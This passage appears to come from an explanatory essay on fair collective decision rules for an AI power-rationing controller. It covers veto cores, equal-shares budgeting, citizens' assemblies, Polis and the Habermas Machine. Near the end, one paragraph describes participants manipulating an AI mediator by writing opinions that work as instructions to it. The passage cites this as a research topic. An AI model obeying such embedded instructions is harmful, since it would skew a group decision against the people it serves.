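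Alamdari and colleagues instead compare policies by rank, so that no one's satisfaction has to be compared with anyone else's. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The set of all possible policies forms a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. For each person, a flat cut through the solid separates the policies they like less than a given policy from those they like more. The share of the volume on the worse side is that person's rating of the given policy, like a percentile in an exam.

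They prove that there is always a policy that every person rates at 1/e (about 37 per cent) or higher, however many people there are and however sharply they disagree. The proof uses the solid's centre of mass, because Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For ℓ combinations of situation and action, the exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), and no higher guarantee holds in every case.

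The town is a simple case with one situation and five actions, so a policy is a mixture of the five plans and the guarantee is 41 per cent. The centre of mass uses each plan a fifth of the time, which is a poor policy because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and wastes two-fifths of shortages on D and E. A second procedure seeks the policy that maximises the lowest rating. In the town, it uses A in about 32 per cent of shortages, B in 23 per cent and C in 45 per cent. Every household prefers this to about 91 per cent of possible mixtures. West and medical households average 7.0 hours, and east households 5.5.

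In an experiment with simulated people, a controller could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Each person cared about one warehouse, and the researchers randomly varied the scale of each person's penalties. Maximising total reward almost ignored one person and produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means complete equality. Favouring the worst-off person produced an index of 0.29, compared with 0.023 for a Borda count over whole policies and 0.019 for the highest-lowest-rating method.

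The result shows that arbitrary scales can badly distort a total, but the researchers had made the scales arbitrary, and some differences in scale are real. If an hour of power became ten times as important to the medical households, their ratings of every mixture would stay the same, and so would the policy. A method that ignores scale prevents people from gaining by exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to people who are in danger.

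The ratings also depend on which policies are possible, including ones the controller will never use. If the town removes D and E from the list of options, the same procedure produces a mixture that uses A, B and C about a third of the time each. The medical households' average falls from 7.0 hours to 6.0, although neither mixture uses D or E. Bad options make up much of the volume of possible policies, so removing them changes everybody's percentiles. A town that adopted this method would need to agree on the list of options as carefully as on the rule.

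Some versions are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that the most people consider their very best is NP-hard, even approximately. The highest-lowest-rating method is fast if the controller can estimate volumes, which makes it more practical for a large system. (The same measure of volume can also define how much a group may veto.)

### When groups disagree about the facts

People may want different policies because they expect different things to happen. The west side might think a surge in demand is likely next week, while the east side does not. A controller is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would be better for one group without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if everyone shared the same forecast, an efficient controller could give each group a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total.

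Giving each person's preferences a fixed weight is not enough when people make different forecasts. Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in *Servant of Many Masters* in which a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, even though neither cares about the colour. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted total after seeing the cake can give both of them an expected 27.

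The general theorem says that a policy is efficient only if it does two things. It judges how good an action is for each group by that group's own beliefs. It also multiplies each group's starting weight by the probability that the group gave to what the controller has since observed. For two equally weighted groups that gave a demand spike probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the calculation after a spike is:

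west: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4  
east: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The west side now has 80 per cent of the total weight and the east side has 20. If both groups give the same odds again and a second spike occurs, the weights become 94 and 6 per cent.

Suppose the controller maximises the weighted average hours of these two groups, leaving out the medical households for simplicity. It chooses B at first and still chooses B after one spike, when the weighted average is 8 hours under B and 7.8 under A. After two spikes, it switches to A, and the east side drops from eight hours to three. The east side had forecast only a 4 per cent chance of this, so it expected to lose 0.2 hours on average. The west side had forecast a 64 per cent chance and expected to gain 0.64 hours.

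An efficient policy for people who hold different beliefs rewards the better forecaster, even if the designer never writes that rule into the software. A household that agreed only to "efficiency" might not notice this.

Some people might knowingly accept a policy that favors whoever's forecasts prove right. A city and a farming district that disagree about next year's rain could reasonably agree to give more of the spare water to the side with the better forecast. Each side would expect to gain, and both would have a reason to forecast carefully. But they would also have to keep the agreement after one of them had lost. Critch and Russell mention this condition, which is hard to meet when the losing side can see the other benefiting.

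The efficiency is also odd, because the bet leaves either Alice or Bob with 30 and the other with nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. Both expected to gain only because they held incompatible beliefs. Philosophers call this *spurious unanimity*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

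Efficiency also does not ensure that both sides benefit. As Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a policy can be efficient even if it serves one party and disregards the other. In the two-spike example, the east side gave up 0.2 expected hours, got nothing in return, and would have done better by insisting on B every time.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else believes and still disagrees. On a real grid, a factory with its own forecasting team would know things that a tenant doesn't, and would gradually gain more say over the tenant's electricity. Critch lists unequal information among the unsolved problems, along with the incentive to misstate one's beliefs. Predicting demand well is a sensible reason to have more influence over the forecast, but it is hard to see why it should entitle anyone to more hours of power.

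Most households would therefore be right to refuse this bargain for electricity they depend on. The town could instead keep each group's weight fixed and combine the forecasts, trusting those with better records. Each side would give up a bet it considered favourable, though at least one side would have been wrong.

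## How can a minority be protected without letting anyone block everything?

Plan B has the approval of 82 of the town's 100 households, but it gives the 18 medical households power for only one hour in ten, when every other plan would give them at least three. Counting approvals doesn't distinguish Plan B from a plan that 18 households with nothing in common mildly dislike. An approval threshold of 90 per cent would stop Plan B, but it would also let any 11 households stop every plan for any reason.

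The town could protect the medical households more selectively by giving them a right that no vote can remove, or by giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. It could also let the majority win most decisions while ensuring that each group wins some.

### Rights outside the vote

If the town guarantees every household with powered medical equipment at least six hours in any shortage, only A and C remain. The majority cycle then disappears, and C wins by 55 households to 45.

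The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trump cards because they override ordinary arguments about what would be best overall. A right also protects one person as firmly as it protects 18. If only one family in the town had a ventilator, the six-hour rule would still protect it, but a veto based on numbers could not.

But rights to a scarce resource can add up to more than the supply. Guaranteeing every household five hours would rule out every plan except C, and guaranteeing six would rule out all of them. Rights also protect people only from harms that someone foresaw, so a rule about medical equipment doesn't help a newborn in an unheated flat. A promise offers even less protection if it is never built into the software, as families at Boston's Henderson School found.

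Another legal philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, objects that people disagree about rights as sincerely as they disagree about everything else. If voters don't decide those questions, judges usually do, and judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote. In the town, this objection is stronger against the six-hour figure than against the right itself. Hardly anyone would deny that a person on a ventilator needs power, but the 82 other households could reasonably ask who decided how many hours.

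### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to protect minorities without listing the harms in advance. Under his *proportional veto*, a group with 30 per cent of the voters can exclude about 30 per cent of the options, provided its members agree on which are worst. The options that no group can exclude form the *proportional veto core*, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option (Micha and Kizilkaya 2026, *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*). Researchers have since applied the idea to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi 2026).

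Moulin's version uses only rankings, so it can pick an option that nobody accepts. For example, ten people might be choosing among eleven options. Each person finds two options unacceptable: a different one for each person, which they rank last, and the eleventh option, which all ten rank second from last. Each person has just enough veto power to exclude their last choice. The vetoes leave only the eleventh option, which nobody accepts, even though nine of the ten people accept each of the others.

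Dong and colleagues avoid this by using approvals as well. They consider three reasons for leaving an option out of the permitted set:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a cohesive minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

An approval threshold handles the first reason. For the second, they define the *disapproval veto core*. A group of s people, out of n in total, blocks an option if all of them disapprove of it and

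share of the options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/n

With 5 plans and 100 households, each household gets an equal veto share of 5/100 = 0.05 of a plan. To exclude a plan, a group needs enough combined shares to cover it and every other plan that any member likes no better, because otherwise the group could end up with one of those instead. The 18 medical households all rank B last, so they need to cover only B, which takes a total of 1. Their shares add up to 0.9, so they can't exclude it. In the formula's terms, they would need to prefer more than 82 per cent of the plans to B, and they prefer only 80 per cent.

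B therefore survives, along with A and C. The 100 households together exclude D and E, so the disapproval veto core permits the same plans as a majority threshold and gives the people on ventilators no additional protection.

The *approval-weighted veto core* gives objectors more power when an option has fewer supporters. It compares the objectors with the people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole town. They block it if

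s / (number who approve of it) > 1 − share of the options that every member prefers to it

It also excludes any option that nobody approves, which removes D and E. The table shows what happens to the other three.

| Plan | Objectors | Plans they all prefer | Objectors ÷ approvers | Must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 east | B, C | 37/63 = 0.59 | 0.60 | Permitted |
| B | 18 medical | A, C, D, E | 18/82 = 0.22 | 0.20 | Blocked |
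| C | 45 west | A, B | 45/55 = 0.82 | 0.60 | Blocked |

Only A is left. It gives the medical households seven hours, the same result as tripling their votes. The total is 32 household-hours, or about 5 per cent, lower than under B.

The west side used the same rule to block C, the medical households' favourite, although C would have given west households five hours and put none of them in danger. A proportional veto depends on how large a group is and how far its members agree, not on how badly they need the electricity.

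The two veto cores differ most for large groups. The next table gives the veto power each core guarantees to a united group, even if everyone else approves everything. The last column shows what would happen if the town doubled everyone's budget under the disapproval veto core.

| Group, out of 100 | Disapproval veto core, s/n | Approval-weighted, s/(n − s) | Doubled budgets, 2s/n |
|---|---|---|---|
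| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 18 | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| 30 | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 45 | 45% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Under the approval-weighted rule, a small group gets only slightly more than its proportional share, while half the town can block everything, so no plan can pass with less than 50 per cent approval. Doubling the budgets would also achieve that, but it would double the power of every small group, and all five of the town's plans would be blocked.

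Each of the five plans is 20 per cent of the options, so a group needs more than 20 per cent veto power to block even one. A group of 15 medical households would have had 18 per cent and could not have blocked B, though each household would have needed electricity just as much.

Under the disapproval veto core, an option can also pass because people who reject it move in. If the town had 21 medical households out of 100, they could block B. If five newcomers then arrived who also reject B but rank it above D and E, the 21 would be exactly a fifth of the town and lose their veto, so B would pass. The approval-weighted core avoids this because a newcomer who rejects B doesn't increase the number who approve of it.

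Both rules make it possible to identify the group behind each exclusion, which Dong and colleagues treat as a basic form of accountability. A utility could tell residents that 18 households blocked B because they ranked it last. It would have to be careful about identifying those households, since that would reveal which homes have medical equipment.

### When a better plan exists

The third reason for excluding an option requires comparing plans. For each plan in a pair, Dong and colleagues count the people who approve of only that plan, plus those who reject both but prefer it. They leave out anyone who approves of both. In the town, leaving out these households removes the cycle. B beats A by 37 to 18 and C by 45 to 18, and A beats C by 45 to 37.

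Their rule, the *disapproval Smith set*, keeps the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. Here this test for a clearly better option keeps only B, which the test for minority protection rejects. Dong and colleagues combine the tests by applying the approval-weighted core first and comparing only the remaining plans, which selects A. Because they chose this order, a plan that a large enough minority has blocked cannot win, however popular it is overall.

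### Tests on five sets of preferences

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on 1,048 cases from five sources. In OpenAI's CoVal data, people ranked four AI answers to ethical questions and could flag answers as unacceptable. The election cases came from surveys taken during political elections. In the kidney cases, 301 people's stated priorities for allocating kidneys were applied to randomly generated patients, and in the driving cases, 137 countries' preferences about self-driving cars were applied to random policies. The synthetic cases used invented voters.

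Minority protection was measured by the veto budget a group would need to block each permitted option. An option fails if some group could have blocked it with less than the standard budget. The table shows the number of cases in which the majority threshold permitted at least one failing option, and the number in which the disapproval veto core permitted an option that fewer than half the voters approved.

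| Source | Cases | Majority threshold fails a minority | Disapproval veto core lacks majority support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidneys | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driving | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted core never failed in either way, as its definition guarantees, so how often the simpler rules failed is more informative. The disapproval veto core could be extremely permissive. In the typical kidney case, only 8 per cent of people approved of the least popular option it allowed.

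Of the majority threshold's 115 synthetic failures, 68 came from the 100 cases in which voters and options were spread along a line and people preferred the options closest to them. Such preferences are single-peaked, which keeps majority voting free of cycles. Majority voting can therefore be consistent and still impose an option that people at one end of the line have a strong shared reason to reject.

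The approval-weighted core did less well on the third test. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer had everybody's approval, but in 132 of those the rule also permitted an answer that somebody rejected. Adding the Smith set removed every such answer, but it left close to a single option in the kidney cases, which may be too few for a town that wants its controller to have some room to choose.

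The tests didn't count cases in which a rule permitted nothing as failures of support, which makes strict rules look better. The tests are good evidence that majority approval and minority protection often conflict. But nobody in these datasets had to live with the result, so they provide little evidence about whether people who lost would accept the outcome.

### Lies, divided minorities and the menu

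Dong and colleagues assume that people report their preferences honestly, but the town's east side would have a reason to lie. Under the disapproval veto core, 21 of its 37 households could block A by falsely ranking it last, which would leave only B and C permitted, and the east side likes both. Under the approval-weighted core, 13 households could block A the same way, but then nothing would pass. The lie would then help the east side only if the operator's fallback gives it more than three hours.

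A minority's veto power also depends heavily on its members agreeing. If two of the 18 medical households owned large batteries and ranked B above E, they could no longer help the others block B without also using veto power on E. The remaining 16 would have a share of 16/82, or 19.5 per cent, just short of what they need to block B on their own.

Micha and Kizilkaya study a similar weakness in rules that rank options or choose several winners. Under a standard guarantee, a group whose members all rank the same set of candidates at the top deserves places in proportion to its size. But the group loses this guarantee if even one member ranks a candidate from outside the set above one inside it. Under the guarantee they propose instead, the group loses at most one place for each different outside candidate who disrupts its agreement. They prove that no smaller uniform penalty is always possible.

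They also show that this is a veto guarantee in reverse. If everyone reverses their ranking, a group's power to keep options out of the top places becomes a power to get options in. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) directly extends vetoes to elections with several winners. Both approaches suit groups large enough to claim several places. A minority entitled to one place, or to slightly less than one plan, can still lose everything over a single disagreement.

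The list of plans matters just as much. No household approves D or E, but removing them from the town's list reverses the result. Each remaining plan is then a third of the list, so the medical households have too little veto power to exclude any. The east side can block A, the west side can block C, and both veto cores permit only B.

An operator could also do the reverse by adding a sixth plan that gives west households one hour, east households none and medical households two. Each plan is then only a sixth of the list, so the 18 medical households can block B even under the weaker rule. Whoever writes the list can therefore switch these households' protection on and off with plans that nobody would ever use.

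This would be hard to fix. Dong and colleagues prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that judge each option independently and meet three mild conditions: treating all voters alike, treating equally liked options alike, and never dropping an option because it gained an approval. Under a threshold, a group can block either every option or none. So a rule that meets the three conditions and gives small groups a limited veto must take into account which other options are available.

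The town can still change who decides which plans are on the list. It could let any group of residents add a plan that meets published technical standards, and close the list before anyone votes. Few households could draw up a dispatch plan themselves. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with technical expertise could represent the public in decisions like these, and a patients' association could represent the 18.

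### When the vetoes leave nothing

A veto strong enough to help the medical households can also stop the town from acting. If one household moved from the west side to the east side and adopted the east side's preferences, the objectors to A would rise to 38 and its approvers would fall to 62. The ratio of objectors to approvers would then be 0.61, above the bar of 0.60, and the approval-weighted core would permit no plan.

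In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the classic warning about vetoes, one member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. A proportional veto is much weaker, since one household in the town can't block anything alone. But several groups using modest vetoes can still together rule out every plan.

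Moulin showed that s/n is the most veto power a rule can guarantee to groups of every size without sometimes ruling out every option. The town must therefore choose between a veto that is slightly too weak for its medical households and one that might leave it without a decision in an emergency.

It could use a different procedure as a backup. In *simultaneous veto*, which Micha and Kizilkaya describe, every household vetoes its least favourite plan at the same steady speed. A plan drops out once it has received 100 units of veto, and the households vetoing it move on to their next worst. In the town, E drops out first, then D, C and B, leaving A. The result is the same if the household changes sides. Because this procedure uses only rankings, it could choose a plan that nobody approves, but the town may have to accept that risk in an emergency default.

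Protecting a minority can also leave everyone else worse off. Researchers measure this with a version of distortion in which an option is worse for a person the farther it is from them. No deterministic rule based only on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3. According to Rossi, the proportional veto core has a distortion of 2m − 1, where m is the number of options, so with five plans it is 9.

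*k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) proposes a sliding scale between the two. The more people rank an option among their top k, the larger the group needed to exclude it. At k = 1, the group must be larger than the option's share of first choices, so the medical households would need more than 37 per cent of the town to exclude B. At k = 5, excluding any plan takes a group of the same size, as in Moulin's rule. Rossi's bounds put the worst-case ratio at 2k + 1 as long as k is smaller than the number of options. Within that range, raising k by 1 strengthens the protection and adds 2 to the ratio.

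These are worst cases, and the town's actual loss was 5 per cent. The model also gives everyone's costs equal weight, which the medical households would dispute.

### A fair share of many decisions

A minority that loses one vote may be content if it wins others. Cities have tested this with *participatory budgeting*, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of the public budget. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a large group can take nearly all of it.

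Suppose the town has $100,000 for improvements. The west side's 45 households back two projects at $45,000 each, the 37 east households back one at $37,000, and the 18 medical households back $18,000 of home batteries. The usual method funds both west projects, leaving $10,000, which is too little for either of the others.

*The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, by Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, describes a voting rule that gives each voter an equal share of the budget and spends it only on projects they voted for. A project wins only if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. In the town, each household gets $1,000. The west side can pay for one project, which uses up its money. The east side's project and the batteries also win, and the three projects use the whole budget.

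In April 2023, Wieliczka, in Poland, became the first place to use the method. Its 6,586 voters had a budget of 1 million złoty (about €220,000) and funded 30 of 64 environmental projects. Each voter's share began at about 151 złoty, but some people's money would have gone unspent because their projects had too little support. The organisers therefore raised everyone's virtual share to 313 złoty, and the winning projects used nearly all of the real budget.

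Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, counted the same ballots under equal shares and under the usual method. Equal shares left 18 per cent of voters with none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 28 per cent under the usual method, which would also have funded nothing in the south of the municipality. The team included the designers of equal shares, and people might have voted differently under different rules. But anyone can check the count, and the gap is large enough to take seriously.

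A refusal under this method can also be explained in plain figures. The 292 supporters of a play area costing 74,000 złoty together started with enough money to fund it. By the time the method reached their project, they had spent some of that money on more popular projects and had 73,300 złoty left, which was 700 too little.

The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares two months later to distribute 50,000 francs. Voters had to divide ten points among at least three projects, a rule meant to discourage them from giving every point to one. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that 17 of the 33 projects won, while only 7 would have won under the usual method. The third and sixth most popular projects, both expensive, lost to 12 cheaper ones. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the usual method would have chosen only citywide projects and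 ones in the central district, while equal shares reached every district.

Pournaras, whose university worked on the trial, reports that 26 per cent more people preferred the method after using it in the vote than before, and 44 per cent more found it fairer. But 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 the second, and those who answered the second were probably the most interested.

*Stadtidee*, Aarau's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), gives a less tidy picture. Residents submitted 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot after city staff checked what was feasible. The others were unworkable, withdrawn or merged. About 1,700 people voted, against a target of 5,000. By the end of 2024, the winners had completed nine projects and needed more time for five. Three others had failed, including one to install public bicycle pumps. The city had spent about 29,000 francs on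 the projects and 59,000 on outside support, publicity and events. Much of the 59,000 was a first-time cost, but it's still a lot to spend on dividing 50,000 francs.

Critics of equal shares point to the big projects it leaves out. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found elections in which the method would have dropped some of the most popular projects for several smaller ones, which satisfied more voters but to a lesser degree. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recomputed 35 local budgets and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied, but slightly reduced total satisfaction. That trade-off looks good for parks and playgrounds but would be bad for a town that needs a single new transformer.

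Equal shares also treats a minority as a set of individual voters. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a scheme for funding culture, gives people budgets both as individuals and as members of groups that judge projects in a particular field. The group budgets can have different weights. A town could similarly give medical needs their own budget, though someone would again have to choose the groups and the weights.

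Software agents voting for residents who stayed at home would sometimes get their wishes wrong. Pournaras describes a study in which more than 50,000 simulated voters stood in for people who abstained, with language models and other software estimating their choices. Errors in these estimates changed the results less under proportional voting methods than under the usual one. The study used older language models, such as GPT-3.5, so current systems might make fewer or different mistakes.

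The same method could share out decisions over time. Suppose the town applies it to its next ten shortages, giving each household a tenth of a decision to put toward plans it approves. The west and east sides use nearly all of theirs on B, which wins eight times. The medical households then help A and C win once each. They are 18 per cent of the town and get their way in two decisions out of ten, which is slightly more than their proportional share, but their power still goes off after an hour in the other eight shortages.

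Taking turns works for parks and street repairs, but people on ventilators need a guaranteed minimum of power in every shortage, which neither taking turns nor a good average over many shortages provides. The $18,000 of batteries would make that minimum less important, and if they ran long enough, those households might even approve B.

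## Does deliberation make a decision more acceptable to those who lose?

The rules for combining preferences all take the town's rankings as given, and each leaves somebody with less than they wanted. Supporters of *deliberation*, in which people exchange reasons before deciding, hope that some people will change their minds. If 28 of the 45 west households heard from a family with a ventilator and decided they could live with five hours of power, plan C would have 83 approvals and overtake B. Others may lose and still disagree, but accept the decision as legitimate because people listened to them and explained it. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*.

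Researchers can detect changed minds by asking the same question before and after a discussion, but they can study losers' consent only among people who have lost a decision. More acceptance isn't always an improvement. If a discussion persuaded the 18 medical households to accept plan B, all 100 households would approve it, but the ventilators would still have mains power for only one hour.

### A panel chosen by lottery

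A *citizens' assembly* is a group of randomly selected residents who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer, so that the assembly resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and social class. Members hear from and question experts and interested parties, then talk in small groups with a neutral facilitator before agreeing on recommendations. A large assembly has about 100 members and takes about 20 days. Organisers often pass on only the proposals that more than 75 per cent of members support.

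That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because members tend to agree by the end of deliberation. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of proposed policies had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

A random panel of 100 can estimate the views of a million people fairly accurately, although a common objection is that it is too small to bind them. If 75 members support a rule, then probably between 66 and 84 per cent of the population would support it after the same 20 days of deliberation. But the rest of the population hasn't deliberated, so the panel's vote is a form of hypothetical consent. It is good evidence of what other people might accept if they heard the same arguments. Ireland dealt with this by holding national referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after its assemblies had recommended the proposals.

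Small minorities are harder to represent. If one household in 200 depended on powered medical equipment, about 60 per cent of randomly drawn panels of 100 would include nobody from such a household. Organisers also usually exclude people with a personal interest in the question. Everyone has an interest in how electricity is rationed, but people on ventilators have such a strong one that a strict organiser might exclude them first. An assembly on power cuts should probably reserve seats for people who depend on medical equipment.

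Organisers can also influence the result through the question they ask, the witnesses they invite and the options they offer. According to research that Kyi and colleagues cite, assemblies are not easy to manipulate through slanted framing. This is less reassuring about options nobody mentions than about arguments that members hear and can challenge. If no witness brings up home batteries, a panel could discuss plans A to E carefully and still miss the best answer.

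### Statements that every group supports

Polis, an online discussion tool, can include far more people than an assembly. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The software groups people who vote alike, then identifies statements that get high agreement in every group.

One way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement, so a large group's support can't make up for a small group's opposition. A statement with 80 per cent support in each of three groups scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. One with 100 per cent support in two groups and 10 per cent in the third scores only 0.10, even if the third group is tiny.

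In the town, plans A, B and C would all score zero, because for each plan there is a group in which nobody approves of it. But all three groups might agree that nobody on a ventilator should lose power for longer than their battery lasts. The town could then impose that limit on the controller, though it would still have to choose a plan.

A minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. It would probably identify 18 households in 100 as a group, but would probably put one household in 200 into a larger group. Polis participants are also usually self-selected, so the groups may not match the population. AI developers have used Polis to let the public help write a chatbot's rules.

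Polis participants vote on separate statements without having to discuss them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Some of them had already built a system that works with people's own written arguments.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They called it the *Habermas Machine*, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

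The participants, usually in groups of five, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks winners from these predicted rankings. The participants then rank a few drafts themselves and criticise the winner in private. The system writes new drafts in response, and the participants rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

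The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote. In the town, it would break the cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, C's 55–45 win over A, and choose A.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate, offering a generous bonus if the group preferred that member's statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. But the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

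Criticism also improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. A separate experiment showed that the preference was not just because people saw the revised statement later.

The team measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a three–two split scores 20 and a four–one split scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after the discussions, as if one person in every five discussions had joined the larger side. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change, so something about the mediation mattered. The AI may not have been the cause,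 since opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won.

Minorities got more than their share of the revised statement, but opinion on the whole moved away from them. They made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Judging by where the text fell between the two sides, their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. But the majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent. In the town, the medical households might see their needs described prominently in a statement that still recommended plan B.

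The researchers also ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions without expert witnesses. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused the shifts.

The experiments show that mediation can bring opinions somewhat closer together. They do not test whether the losing side would consent to a decision, because no real decision followed any of these discussions.

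### Agreement and its critics

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right thing to measure. Volpe argued in 2025 that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussions built around reaching consensus, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg instead argued, in a letter to *Science* summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025), that participants may have trusted the AI because they misunderstood how it worked and thought it more objective than it was.

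Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, proposes judging discussions by the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Members rate a few dozen considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. The group's score is:

1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

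Suppose two people's rankings of the policies have a correlation of 0.8, but their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of only 0.2. The gap is 0.6, and the pair scores −0.2. Two people who disagree about the policies exactly as much as about the considerations score 1. People can therefore score well by understanding what divides them, even if they never agree. The index suits a town with one scarce resource better than a measure of consensus would, because the west side and the medical households will still want different plans after any discussion.

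In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they had tested only groups of five or fewer, and that seeking wide endorsement in a larger group could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this from a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. AI judges gave the winning statements about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4, but the judges found them less representative of the agents' views.

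Participants can also try to manipulate an AI mediator by writing opinions that work as instructions to it. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), examines how the success of such attacks depends on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric.

Other people may decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A town that used an AI mediator to discuss its AI controller might therefore hear least from the residents who most distrusted the controller.

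### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested losers' consent directly. They recruited 181 online workers in the United States, who voted on three workplace proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. After each vote, every participant saw a simulated decision that went against their own view.

About half the participants in the experiment first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen independently of who was interviewed, explored a display of other people's views before seeing each decision. The display placed each person by a model's estimate of how much they supported the proposal. Participants opened at least three profiles, one from each part of the range, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices. This produced four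 groups of 42 to 48 people: interview and display, interview only, display only, and neither.

The table shows how much the display changed the answers of people who had not been interviewed. The units are standard deviations, which measure how widely answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Feeling that they had learned about the topic | +0.93 |
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 |
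| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 |
| Actual support for the policy | +0.10, no clear change |

The effects on compliance and input are less certain than the three above them. People who used the display also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but did not reliably become more curious about them or more willing to engage. Hearing the other side made some people expect further conversation to go badly.

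The interview made people feel about half a standard deviation more heard. But the display then raised their trust by only about 0.18, compared with 0.71 for people who had not been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have taken defeat harder. One interviewee said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard." The groups were small, but this should worry an operator that plans to consult residents at length and then do what it already intended to do.

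The researchers chose the profiles in advance so that the display would match each decision. Participants on both sides of the $30 wage question saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This was a sensible way to make everyone lose, but it means that trust rose for outcomes the researchers had fixed, backed by crowds they had selected. An operator could use the same technique to defend a bad plan, so a higher legitimacy score is weak evidence that a decision deserves to be accepted.

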